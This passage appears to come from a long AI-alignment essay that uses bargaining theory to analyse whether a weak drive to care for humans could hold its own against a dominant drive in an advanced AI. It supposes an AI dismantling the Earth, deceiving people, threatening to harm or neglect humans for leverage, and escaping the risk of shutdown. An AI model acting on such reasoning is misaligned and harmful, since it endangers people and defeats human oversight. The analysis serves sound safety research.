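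Kaczmarek and colleagues think the size of the bargain can be set in a non-arbitrary way. They suggest that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both of her questions at once, so she should bargain over them together. No human can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so people don't have to bargain over everything at once. An AI that could plan the use of a whole galaxy in one decision would have to bargain over a much larger set of options, which would favour a value that takes very little to satisfy. But this proposal is about how an agent *should* frame its choices, and an AI might frame them differently.

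### Fallbacks an AI might really have

There could be a fact about what happens in an AI when its values conflict and nothing resolves the conflict. The system might stop acting or continue with the policy it was already following, or its main drive might take over.

Stopping may be better for the care drive than the zero assumed in the earlier calculations. People would often be alive already, and they might stay alive if the AI did nothing. The care drive, being satiable, would then have everything it wanted without an agreement, so it would reject any bargain that left humans with less.

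If the AI's current policy continues when its values fail to agree, each value's fallback is the payoff it gets from what the AI was already doing. Economists call this payoff an inside option. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a married couple who disagree but stay together without cooperating much. What each spouse gets from staying is their inside option, while their outside option is what they would get from a divorce. Two values in one mind are more like the couple who stay married, since it is hard to see how either value could leave.

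Suppose the existing policy uses 0.02 of the unit on people and 0.5 on the main drive's aims, and wastes the rest. The linear care drive's share is then 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.48, or about 0.025, most of which comes from the existing policy. A care drive with little weight could therefore do fairly well if the AI's habits, perhaps left over from training as an assistant, already favoured people. It would do badly if the AI had already started on a plan that ignored them.

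The worst case for humans is that the main drive can act alone. This is close to Cotton-Barratt and Greaves's suggestion that an agent that reaches no moral agreement might do whatever is best on other grounds. If the main drive could secure 0.9 of the unit without the care drive, only 0.1 would be left to bargain over, and the linear care drive would get 0.001. If the main drive could secure everything, the care drive would get nothing. The table compares the fallbacks for a care drive with a weight of 0.01, assuming the drives bargain over everything at once.

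| If the drives fail to agree | Linear care drive's share | Satiable care drive |
|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 0.01 | fully satisfied |
| Each gets its worst outcome on the Pareto frontier | 0.01 | 1 percent satisfied |
| A lottery picks one drive to decide, and leftovers go to the other | 0.01 | 1 percent satisfied |
| Each spends a budget equal to its weight | 0.01 | fully satisfied |
| The main drive secures 0.9 alone | 0.001 | fully satisfied |
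| The main drive secures everything alone | 0 | gets nothing |

The satiable drive does better when the main drive can secure 0.9 of everything alone than under the lottery, even though the lottery sounds fairer. This is because the main drive still has a tenth of everything to gain from an agreement in the first case, but almost nothing after a lottery with no waste.

### Being stuck and walking away

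These calculations count what the main drive could get alone as its fallback, and so subtract it. Many economists would instead call this an outside option and treat it differently.

In Muthoo's main example, Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient, they will probably settle on £60,000. Now suppose another buyer makes Aruna a firm offer of £55,000. If we treat this offer as her fallback, she is sure of a £5,000 profit and gets half of the remaining £15,000, so the price rises to £62,500. But Mohan could reply that she would be foolish to leave for £55,000 when she was already going to get £60,000 from him. According to the *outside-option principle*, the other offer changes the price only if it beats the deal she would have made without it. If the offer were £65,000, Mohan would have to match it but not exceed it.

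Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested these rival predictions on people bargaining in a laboratory. The results favoured the outside-option principle over the older practice of treating outside options as fallbacks. Their explanation is that a bargainer can use an outside option only by threatening to take it, and the threat is not credible if taking the option would leave the bargainer worse off than the deal on offer.

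In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (2017), Anbarci and Feltovich had participants earn their fallback payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one person's fallback was worth more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. People still responded less to their bargaining positions than the theory predicts. If people generally underuse their advantages, they might ignore a modest outside option for reasons unrelated to credibility. Values inside an AI may not share that tendency, so the argument about credibility is probably a better guide to them than the participants' behaviour.

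The theory doesn't always yield the principle either. Abreu and Manea's *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* studies a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If one values the good at 100 and the other at 60, the principle predicts a price of 60 when everyone is very patient. Abreu and Manea confirm this for strategies that depend only on the current state of the talks. When strategies can also depend on earlier events, any price from 50 to 100 is possible, and the parties can lose some of the value of a deal through delay.

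If the principle holds inside a mind, it makes a large difference to the linear care drive. Suppose both drives get nothing while deadlocked, and the main drive can get 0.9 by leaving. The ordinary bargain already gives it 0.99, so it has no reason to leave. The care drive keeps 0.01, ten times what it got when we subtracted the 0.9. The option to act alone matters only when it is worth more than 0.99. If it is worth 0.995, the main drive gets that and the care drive gets 0.005, whereas subtracting the 0.995 would leave the care drive 0.00005.

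The satiable care drive is also easier to satisfy when we treat acting alone as an outside option. It then gets all of k if the main drive would lose at least k by acting alone. If we instead subtract what the main drive can get alone, that loss must be at least a hundred times k. Under either treatment, the care drive gets nothing if the main drive can secure everything alone.

Acting alone may not count as walking away. An owner who sells her house to somebody else ends the talks for good, but a main drive might be able to run the mind at 90 percent efficiency during the disagreement and still make a deal later. In that case 0.9 is what it gets while the talks are stuck, so 0.9 is a true fallback and the care drive is back to 0.001. Acting alone clearly resembles the house sale only if it is irreversible. If it meant killing the people the care drive cares about, or deleting the care drive,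 there would be nothing left to negotiate.

Chance can also end talks that neither party wants to leave. Muthoo supposes that each day there is a small chance that the housing market will pick up and Aruna and Mohan will trade with other people instead, at profits of £3,000 and £7,000. These profits do count as fallbacks, even though neither would give up the current deal to get them. They are effectively dividing the remaining £10,000, and an equal split gives a price of £58,000.

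For an AI, the equivalent might be a shutdown by its developers while its drives were deadlocked. If shutdown were the main risk of delay, the relevant fallback would be the world after the shutdown. Suppose people in that world would eventually use half of the unit and the main drive would get nothing. The linear care drive would then get 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.505. This assumes that people could still shut the AI down, but an AI that already controlled most of the world's resources would probably face little risk of that.

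### When several large drives can act without the care drive

The main drive may be several drives, none of which can run the mind alone, though together they might run it without the care drive. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) study groups of bargainers who could leave the others out in this way. They add one axiom to a version of Nash's axioms. If one bargain is chosen over another and no group could block either, then at least one way of scaling up everyone's payoffs, with the threats unchanged, must not reverse the choice.

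Ray and Vohra's solution still subtracts from each party's payoff what that party would get if no groups formed. What a group could get by breaking away only rules out bargains that would give the group a reason to leave. It doesn't affect how the parties choose among the remaining bargains. For a single party, the payoff from leaving alone can either be subtracted or only rule out bargains, depending on whether it is the same as the party's payoff when no arrangement exists. Their axioms don't allow a group's payoff from breaking away to be subtracted.

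They give an example in which three equal parties can produce 1 together. The first two can produce 0.8 without the third, and if neither agreement forms, everyone gets nothing. If the first two each had a fallback of 0.4, the third party would get only a third of the remaining 0.2, or about 0.07. If the pair's option to leave is instead a constraint on the agreement, and the pair can threaten any division of its 0.8, the third party gets the whole 0.2.

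Ray and Vohra argue that the third party should get even more. If the pair left, its two equal members would have to bargain over their 0.8 and would settle on 0.4 each, so that is the most they can believably threaten to take. Giving just one of them 0.4 is enough to defeat the threat, which leaves 0.3 each for the other member and the third party.

We can extend this to a mind with two large drives, each with a weight of 0.495, and the care drive with its 0.01. If the large drives could get a total of 0.9 by shutting out the care drive, they would have no reason to do so, because the ordinary bargain already gives them 0.99. If they could get 0.995 and divide it however they liked, the care drive's share would fall to 0.005. If they could only credibly threaten to split the 0.995 equally, giving one of them 0.4975 would be enough to keep it from leaving, and the care drive would still get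 just under 0.01. But a fixed equal split seems doubtful inside a single mind, because two drives that both stood to gain from shutting out the care drive could presumably adjust the terms until neither preferred to stay in the three-way bargain.

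## What could a minor drive to care for humans withhold, and for how long?

Under Nash's rule, the care drive's share depends on how much the main drive would lose without an agreement, so the care drive needs something to withhold. The simplest candidate is consent, if the mind acts only when all of its values consent.

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argues that some minds behave like this. He describes an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom. An indifferent agent would swap one for the other freely, but this one refuses to trade even though it has no preference between them. Preferences with such gaps are *incomplete*. A committee of two would choose the same way if one member liked pepperoni, the other liked mushrooms, and every change needed both votes. They would agree to add either topping to a plain cheese pizza, but never to replace one with the other.

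Wentworth argues that any agent with finitely many options and preferences that don't run in circles chooses as some committee with a unanimity rule would. He suspects that people are roughly like this, with subagents that constantly negotiate over what to do.

Weights don't matter under a unanimity rule. A care drive with a weight of a trillionth could block a plan to dismantle the Earth as easily as one with a weight of a half. If people were already alive and well, the satiable drive would need only a veto.

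However, a weak drive to care for humans may not have a veto. Wentworth starts with an agent's preferences and constructs a committee to fit them. A mind that adds up its values can rank any two outcomes, so a committee with one member represents it. The drive is then a small term in that member's utility function and can't block anything. It has a veto only if the mind would refuse some losses to humans no matter what it gained elsewhere, which is a lot to assume about a value the mind barely holds. One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a looser reading, in which a decision needs agreement only among the subagents strong enough to block it. A weak drive might not be one of them.

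### Trading vetoes away

Wentworth later changed his mind about these committees, after Soares persuaded him that the members would trade away their vetoes. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explain the argument with another pizza example. John and David start with a plain cheese pizza and get three random offers to swap their current pizza for a different one. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza.

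John and David both like sausage best and cheese least, but they disagree about anchovy. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes block the route from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

They can fix this with a contract in which John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

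This contract could be bad for one of them if the offers were lopsided. If chances to go from anchovy to pepperoni came up much more often than chances to go from mushroom to anchovy, David would lose a lot of anchovy pizzas and get few back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery at the signing, which decides whether each concession takes effect. They set the odds so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy doesn't change, and the only effect is to turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni ones.

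They don't give odds for the offers, but if each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, then in the randomised contract John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 7/9.

| Final pizza | David's utility | John's utility | Chance with vetoes | Chance if both give them up | Chance with the randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
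| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

With vetoes, David and John each have an expected utility of 3.024. If both give up their vetoes for certain, David gets 3.056 and John gets 3.104. The randomised contract gives each of them 3.072. Both contracts are better than the vetoes for both people, but John prefers the first and David the second. Wentworth and Lorell write that "all we have left is a bargaining problem", and their argument doesn't settle which contract David and John would sign.

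A veto gives a drive a good fallback to bargain from, but the drive may lose the veto through bargaining. Suppose the main drive wants a reactor that would slightly endanger people, the care drive wants an asteroid defence that would slightly set back the main drive, and each blocks the other's project. Both drives do better by approving both projects if the defence would save more lives than the reactor would take, and the main drive would gain more from the reactor than it would lose from the defence. After enough deals like this, the mind would act on a single ranking of options, and no drive would have a veto. The care drive would accept only a ranking that kept people as safe as before, but it would then depend on the mind to keep following that ranking.

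### Can the gaps stay open?

Wentworth and Lorell concluded that an agent with gaps in its preferences must either fill them or pass up gains. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) disputes this by proposing a different rule for making choices. An agent that swaps pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom ends up worse off, although neither swap went against its preferences. Under the proposed rule, the agent compares whole plans and won't follow one that ends in mushroom if another available plan would have ended in pepperoni. It may still choose either pepperoni or anchovy, so that gap in its preferences remains.

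Wentworth objected in the comments that such an agent fills the gaps in its preferences as soon as it picks a plan, because it then acts as if they were complete. The reply was that its actions don't reveal a preference. If a mule can't compare hay with water and starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water.

Even if this reply works, it gives people little protection. Suppose one plan leaves the Earth alone and another dismantles it, which satisfies the main drive slightly better. The care drive ranks the first plan higher and the main drive the second, so the mind as a whole has no preference. A unanimity committee that starts with the Earth intact leaves it intact, whereas a mind that follows the proposed rule may pick either plan. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth said he normally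 takes "no preference" to mean that the agent won't trade either option for the other, which is the reading that protects a minor value. The other side took it to mean that the agent doesn't mind which one it gets.

The dispute began when Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) sets out the current version, in which developers would train agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to keep running for one length of time rather than another. This gap in its preferences makes the agent neutral about shutdown, but the care drive needs a mind that is not neutral about whether people survive.

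### What else could the care drive withhold?

A drive without a veto might still contribute something useful to the rest of the mind. Its leverage is then what the main drive would lose without that contribution, or what the main drive would have to give up to replace it, if that is less. Suppose the main drive would lose half of the unit without the contribution but could replace it by giving up a thousandth. The linear care drive with a weight of 0.01 then gets 0.00001 instead of 0.005. The satiable drive needs little leverage at this weight, so it would still get everything it wants.

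Refusing can also hurt the people the care drive cares about, which weakens the drive's fallback. Suppose a breakdown would cause the main drive to lose half of the unit but would also harm people who rely on the AI for medicine or food. If the linear care drive counts that harm as 0.002 of the unit worse than getting nothing, its share falls from 0.005 to about 0.003.

The care drive could withhold its consent to self-modification. If an AI expects to improve itself or build successors, almost everything it will ever control may depend on those changes. Whether it needs the care drive's consent depends on how it makes them. If it changes itself only when all its values approve, nothing can substitute for that consent, and the care drive has very strong leverage. If the part of the mind that designs the next version already serves the main drive, the care drive has no leverage. Refusing would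 usually leave people as they are, which is acceptable to a drive that cares about existing humans. But it would hurt them if the improved mind would have cured their diseases, or if a more dangerous AI took the lead in the meantime.

*Effort.* The care drive could withhold mainly the work that helps people, since the main drive presumably motivates its own projects. The main drive needs that work only while it gets something in return, such as income or people's cooperation, so a mind that no longer depended on people could do without it. The main drive could also do the same work for its own reasons, as a shopkeeper can be polite to customers without liking them. And a refusal would mainly hurt the people the work was meant to help, so effort seems like the weakest of these options.

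*Skills learned together with caring.* Training might develop an AI's concern for people along with its understanding of them, so that both depend on the same parts of the network. Removing the concern would then damage the understanding. This would protect the care drive from deletion more than it would give the drive something to withhold in a bargain, because the AI could still use that understanding to persuade or deceive people for its main drive, without conceding anything to the care drive. The protection would last until the AI could relearn that understanding separately or no longer had much use for it.

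*Information.* Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two parties who jointly own a machine, and suggests that one might accept less control over it in exchange for information that only the other has. Two drives that draw on the same memory probably have no private information to trade, unless the care drive leads the mind to notice things about people that the mind would otherwise overlook.

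A drive that could not withhold anything useful might still be able to do deliberate damage, but that would be a threat rather than a refusal to cooperate.

### Leverage that runs out

Most of these contributions would matter less as the AI became more capable. Suppose that without the care drive's cooperation, the main drive would lose half of the unit now but only a millionth of it later, once it has replaced most of what the care drive contributes. If the two drives renegotiate then, the linear care drive's share falls from 0.005 to 0.00000001. A binding contract made earlier would keep it at 0.005.

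The satiable drive has much less to fear. The table again uses Yudkowsky's sunlight figure, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, for what it needs.

| Care drive | If the main drive would lose half | If the main drive would lose a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight 0.01 | share of 0.005 | share of 0.00000001 |
| Satiable, weight 0.01 | fully satisfied | fully satisfied |
| Satiable, weight of a millionth | fully satisfied | 1/450 satisfied |
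| Satiable, weight of a billionth | fully satisfied | 1/450,000 satisfied |

If people need the full amount to survive, the fractions in the last column are the chances that the mind would spare them.

The column for a loss of one half assumes that the main drive would lose that half permanently. If the main drive could eventually replace the care drive's contribution, it could wait, and its only loss would come from the delay. For a patient AI, that loss might be very small. Suppose that keeping people alive would delay the main drive by a month, the upper end of Redwood Research's estimate, and that the loss grows in proportion to the length of the delay. A satiable drive with a weight of 0.01 then gets all it wants only if its refusal would delay the main drive by at least 100 months, or a little over eight years. With a weight of a millionth, the delay would have to last more than 80,000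 years. A very weak drive therefore needs to contribute something that the main drive could not replace for a very long time, if ever.

Political scientists have studied the same difficulty between states. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) notes that war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. But nothing forces a state to keep to that division once it becomes stronger. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can therefore lead to war even when both sides know everything relevant about each other.

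For example, suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 a year, and war would destroy a fifth of that value. A state with an even chance of winning this year can expect 0.4 a year from fighting now, or 4 over ten years. If its chance of winning will drop to 10 percent next year, its rival will then need to offer only 0.08 a year to keep the peace. Even if the rival hands over the whole territory for the first year, the declining state gets only 1.72 from ten years of peace, so it fights. If its chance would drop only to 45 percent, it could get as much as 4.24 from peace, and the two could avoid a war.

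In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon describes a similar explanation that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give for revolutions. When the poor are temporarily strong, the rich would like to buy them off by promising future redistribution. But the poor know that they will be weaker later, and that the rich will then have no reason to keep the promise.

In a mind that is becoming more capable, the care drive is in the same position as the poor. It would do best to get its share in advance, as the declining state might. But people need protection for as long as they live, and the main drive can't provide centuries of restraint in advance. At most, it could give people things that would be hard to take back later.

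### What could make a mind keep an early bargain?

States have no court above them to enforce their agreements, but a mind might have something like one, since a single decision process turns all its values into actions. Decision theorists call an agent *resolute* if it sticks to its original plan even when it would now prefer to do something else. A resolute mind would keep the early bargain even after the care drive had lost its leverage. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* equates resoluteness with what AI alignment researchers call updatelessness. Whether an advanced AI would be resolute is an open question, and an AI that became resolute might stick only to plans it made afterward.

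The mind could also merge its values into one utility function, as Wentworth and Lorell expect, so that no separate parties remain to renegotiate. But a weighted sum of two linear utilities can't preserve a bargain that promises 0.005 to one drive. Maximizing it gives everything to the drive with the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, every division scores the same. Critch raises this problem for flat Pareto frontiers and suggests adjusting the parties' utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves. The satiable drive doesn't need this adjustment, because its frontier has a corner where people have enough. Maximizing a weighted sum picks that corner as long as the drive's weight is above about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

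A bargain may also survive because the main drive would gain too little by breaking it. It would gain almost 0.005 by reneging on the linear care drive, but less than a billionth by reneging on the satiable one. If the losses from reopening old agreements, such as time spent on new negotiations, outweighed the smaller gain, the mind would keep its bargain with the satiable drive.

One such deterrent could arise if the main drive is really several drives. Each might expect to be weak at some point and want old agreements to hold. Breaking an agreement with the care drive would then set a bad precedent for all of them. But they could agree on an exception for a drive that none of them would ever resemble, so this protection seems less dependable than the others.

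It isn't obvious that a mind should always honour its old bargains. Lloyd worries that a person who handled moral uncertainty by internal bargaining would end up ruled by the "dead hand" of evidence she no longer accepts. Suppose two of her theories strike a deal that favours the less credible one if some unlikely event occurs. If she then learns that the event has occurred and that her old evidence was misleading, it seems strange for her to follow a theory she hardly believes because of a bet based on that evidence. Lloyd proposes that she honour the contracts her theories *would have made* back then if they had known what she knows now.

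An AI that followed Lloyd's rule would not drop the care drive just because that drive had lost its leverage, since the main drive needed the care drive's cooperation when they made the deal. The AI would cut the care drive's share if it discovered that the main drive had never needed that cooperation.

### Bets between drives

Even if every party keeps to a contract, the contract can shift weight from one party to another. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

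If the robot always splits the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement in advance, although one of them will end up with nothing.

Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal policy for parties with different beliefs maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated using that party's own beliefs. After each observation, the robot multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to the observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the cake. No policy with fixed weights can give both of them an expected utility of 27.

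Because these weights belong to a sum, a weight of 0.01 means something different here than in the Nash product. Suppose the care drive starts with a weight of 0.01, and the mind makes ten observations before it divides its resources. If the main drive gave each observation a probability of 0.9 and the care drive gave it 0.6, the care drive's weight falls to about 0.0002. If the two probabilities are swapped, its weight rises to about 0.37.

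For the linear care drive, this is a long-shot bet. It gets nothing while its weight in the sum is below a half and everything once it is above, which in this example takes twelve observations in its favour. The satiable drive gets all it needs at either of the two weights reached after ten observations. The main drive would have to predict better 42 times in a row to push the satiable drive's weight below the level at which people lose their sunlight.

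Critch notes that this process could feel like finding the answer to a moral question. A mind whose care drive had lost many of these bets might think it had learned from experience that people don't matter much, even though the bets may have had nothing to do with how much people matter.

These bets change the drives' weights only if the drives assign different probabilities to what the AI observes. Drives that use a single model of the world seem likely to assign the same probabilities, although the subagents in Lee and colleagues' model assign different ones. For instance, a care drive that developed through friendly conversations might assume that people are usually honest, and lose weight each time someone lied to the AI.

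Critch and Russell add that such contracts work only if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled, so the commitment problem returns. The result also doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch points out that serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal, and that his theorem doesn't account for what each party could get without a deal. If the care drive has nothing to withhold when the drives make their contract, it might start with a weight of zero, which accurate predictions can't raise.

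## Could the minor drive make threats, or be threatened?

A drive that makes a threat commits to leaving the others worse off than if it only withheld its help, even though carrying out the threat would often leave it worse off too. Nash's original bargaining solution takes the fallbacks as given, so it doesn't cover threats. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended it to cases where the parties choose their own fallbacks.

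Nash's model has two stages. Each party first commits to a threat, meaning what it will do if the talks fail, and the payoffs from the two threats become the disagreement point. The parties then divide the gains over that point by his usual rule. Each party therefore picks its threat for its effect on the bargain and hopes never to carry it out.

The model takes a simple form when payoffs come in a common unit, such as money, that the parties can hand to each other. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, derive it as follows. Let T be the most that the two parties could produce together, and let p and q be what they would get if both carried out their threats. With equal weights, each gets its fallback plus half the surplus, so one party gets

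p + ½(T − p − q) = ½T + ½(p − q)

and the other gets ½T − ½(p − q). Only the difference between p and q matters. One party wants to make it as large as possible, even if that means lowering p, and the other wants to make it as small as possible. This contest is a zero-sum game, so it has a value d, the difference that each side can hold the other to by playing well. The parties end up with ½T + ½d and ½T − ½d.

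One of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples could describe a joint project. A planner chooses between two versions of it, and a wrecker either goes along or ruins it. The wrecker's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrecker goes along | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Wrecker ruins it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If neither could make binding threats, the planner would choose version A and the wrecker would go along, because ruining the project gets it nothing. The wrecker would get 1 and the planner 5. In Nash's model, the wrecker commits to ruining the project if there is no deal, which would leave both with nothing. The difference in their payoffs, d, is then 0, whereas if the wrecker went along, the planner could hold d to −4. Since T is 6, each party gets 3, so the wrecker gains 2 by making the threat.

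The harm a threat would do to the party carrying it out also matters. Suppose that ruining version A would reduce the wrecker's own payoff by 1. The best difference it can guarantee is then −1, and the shares become 2.5 and 3.5.

### Threats between unequal drives

With unequal weights, the care drive gets c + w × (T − m − c), as before. We can rearrange this as

wT + (1 − w)c − wm

The care drive chooses the threat that makes (1 − w)c − wm as large as possible, and the main drive chooses the one that makes it as small as possible. At a weight of 0.01, each unit of threatened harm to the main drive raises this quantity by 0.01, and each unit of harm to the care drive lowers it by 0.99. A threat therefore helps the care drive only if it would hurt the main drive more than 99 times as much as it would hurt the care drive. The main drive benefits from any threat that would hurt it less than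 99 times as much as it would hurt the care drive.

In the project example, a wrecker with a weight of 0.01 would get only 0.06 by threatening to ruin everything, but 1 by going along. The threat is worth making only if the wrecker's weight is above one sixth. If the wrecker is instead the main drive, with a weight of 0.99, its threat gets it 5.94 and leaves the care drive with 0.06 rather than 5.

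These results assume that both drives' payoffs can be measured in a common unit. Two linear drives that share one budget can use resources as that unit. For other cases, *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2015) describes a method that rescales the parties' utilities, treats them as transferable, and keeps the resulting solution only if the parties could reach it without transfers. With two parties, this gives the same result as Nash's threat model.

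The formula can also produce a negative share, which makes no sense for a fraction of a budget. We can assume a drive's share never falls below zero, so making a threat no longer helps once its target has nothing left to give up. The formula also assumes that the threats are binding, which is much harder to defend inside one mind.

### Threatening the people the care drive values

The care drive is especially vulnerable to threats because it values people, and people can suffer fates that it ranks below getting nothing. By contrast, if the main drive only wants resources, the worst anyone can do to it is leave it with none.

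Suppose both fallbacks start at zero, and the main drive commits to hurting people if the talks fail. If the linear care drive counts that harm as h units worse than getting nothing, its share falls from 0.01 to 0.01 − 0.99h, which reaches zero when h is about 0.0101. To take everything from the main drive, the care drive would have to push the main drive's fallback down to −99, which is about 9,800 times as much harm.

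If people are already doing well, the main drive only needs to threaten neglect. In the earlier case where the AI's existing policy would continue during a deadlock, the linear care drive got a share of about 0.025, mostly because the policy already gave people 0.02. If the main drive could commit to cutting people off during a deadlock, while still getting its own 0.5, the care drive's share would fall to 0.005.

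The satiable drive is much harder to extort, because a weight of 0.01 is far more than it needs. With both fallbacks at zero, the main drive gains nothing by threatening to kill everyone, since people already get nothing without an agreement. The satiable drive would give up part of its share only if threatened with something it considers worse than extinction by about 22 million times as much as it considers survival better than extinction. At a weight of a millionth the figure is about 2,200, and at a billionth it is only 1.2. These figures also shrink if the main drive would do well in a deadlock. In an AI that could keep people alive and suffering for a very long time, the main drive might be able to threaten something that bad, but the most it could gain is less than a billionth of what it already has.

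### What the care drive could threaten

Threats would help the care drive most when the main drive could secure the whole unit of resources alone, since the care drive would otherwise have no leverage. If the care drive could commit to destroying some of those resources, there would be a surplus to bargain over, and a satiable drive with a weight of 0.01 would need to threaten only about one part in 22 million. It would also have little to lose by sabotage if failing to agree meant the end of humanity anyway.

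Sabotage is a worse idea when people are alive and depend on the AI. Suppose sabotage would make the main drive lose half of the unit, but the disruption would hurt people by an amount that the linear care drive counts as 0.01. Threatening sabotage would gain the care drive 0.005 and lose it 0.0099, so the care drive would do better not to make the threat.

If the main drive is really several drives, they might threaten one another, and a weak drive could be useful as an ally. Kohlberg and Neyman give a formula for three parties of equal standing. Each party's score is how far ahead of the other two it would finish if it fought them, and the score is negative if it would finish behind. Its share is a third of the total, plus a third of the difference when the average of the other two scores is subtracted from its own.

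Suppose two large drives are evenly matched, and the care drive would get nothing if they joined forces against it, so its number is −1. If its help would make no difference in a fight between them, the large drives' numbers are both 0 and the care drive gets nothing. If whichever drive it joined would finish 0.2 ahead, the large drives' numbers are both −0.2 and the care drive gets about 0.07. But if, in that second case, the large drives could also jointly threaten people with harm worth 0.2, the care drive's number falls to −1.2 and it again gets nothing.

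### Would either drive believe the other?

In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), John Harsanyi explains that players in Nash's cooperative games can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Players in non-cooperative games can't commit themselves this way. Reinhard Selten later refined the theory of non-cooperative games to exclude strategies that would be irrational to carry out. Kohlberg and Neyman point out that without commitment, the wrecker's threat is not credible and the predicted payoffs are 1 and 5.

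The same doubt applies if the main drive threatens to hurt people. Once the talks have failed, hurting them would use up resources without benefiting the main drive. If the two drives share the same knowledge, both would know this, so a bluff would fail. But if a drive really had bound itself to carrying out a threat, the other could verify this by inspecting the commitment, so shared knowledge may make real commitments more effective.

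Whether a drive can bind itself depends on how the mind turns its values into actions. If every action needs the care drive's consent, the main drive can't carry out a threat against people. Resoluteness would protect an early bargain for humans, but it could also make threats against them believable, because a resolute mind might carry out threats as reliably as it keeps agreements.

Anger can also make a person's costly threat credible. *Credible Threats* (2025) describes a game in which one player chooses whether to enter, and if she does, the other chooses whether to share or punish. Punishing costs him money, so he shares if he is calm. But if he has threatened to punish and thinks she believed him, he expects her to stay out. If she enters anyway, he is surprised and frustrated, and in his anger he prefers to punish. This seems unlikely to work between drives that can predict each other,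 since neither would be surprised.

An audience can also make a threat credible. In an example from *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, an extortionist has twenty targets and one of them resists. The extortionist loses something by carrying out the threat, but doing so deters the other nineteen from resisting. A mind with just two drives has no such audience, but in a mind with many small drives, a dominant drive might gain from punishing one of them to deter the rest.

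It also matters to the victim whether others are watching. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, paying an extortionist $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000 because it encourages others to try extortion, whereas a successful trade encourages more trade. If a care drive gave in to one large drive, the others might soon threaten it too.

Some threats need no commitment because the aggressor would be willing to carry them out anyway. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, find that a continuous stream of concessions appeases such an aggressor better than a lump sum. An aggressor that has already received everything has no reason not to threaten again, but one that is still receiving concessions would lose the rest by attacking. If the care drive had to give up its share to keep people safe, gradual concessions would therefore work better.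 Schwarz and Sonin add that a self-enforcing peace may be impossible if the parties are risk-averse, as a drive concerned with human survival could well be.

### Threats that a drive carries out while it waits

Nash's threats take effect after the talks have collapsed, when they are hardest to believe. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games With Contracts*, study a negotiation between two equally patient parties. In every round, each party makes a demand and takes an action that immediately affects both. They can sign an enforceable contract at any time, and it then governs the rest of the game. In this model, a party carries out its threat while it waits for the other to concede, as a union does when it strikes.

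Each party also has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed strategy, such as never accepting less than a certain amount. A rational party can imitate a stubborn one, and the two sides then try to outlast each other. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, each party can guarantee itself almost what it would get in Nash's threat model. It can do so by demanding that amount and taking the action Nash recommends as a threat until the other side gives in.

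Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, also support Nash's threat solution. They develop a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue about how to choose among the possible equilibria. They apply the same reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where they say enforcing threats is "much less problematic" than in Nash's one-off game. The parties still need some way to make the final contract binding.

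This is bad for the care drive, since a main drive that couldn't commit to future cruelty might still be able to neglect people a little each day until the care drive gave in. But the 2007 result depends on each party suspecting that the other might be stubborn. Abreu and Pearce show that without that suspicion, the theory allows a wide range of efficient divisions. Two drives that know each other fully may have no such suspicion, and then the theory doesn't predict whether threats would work.

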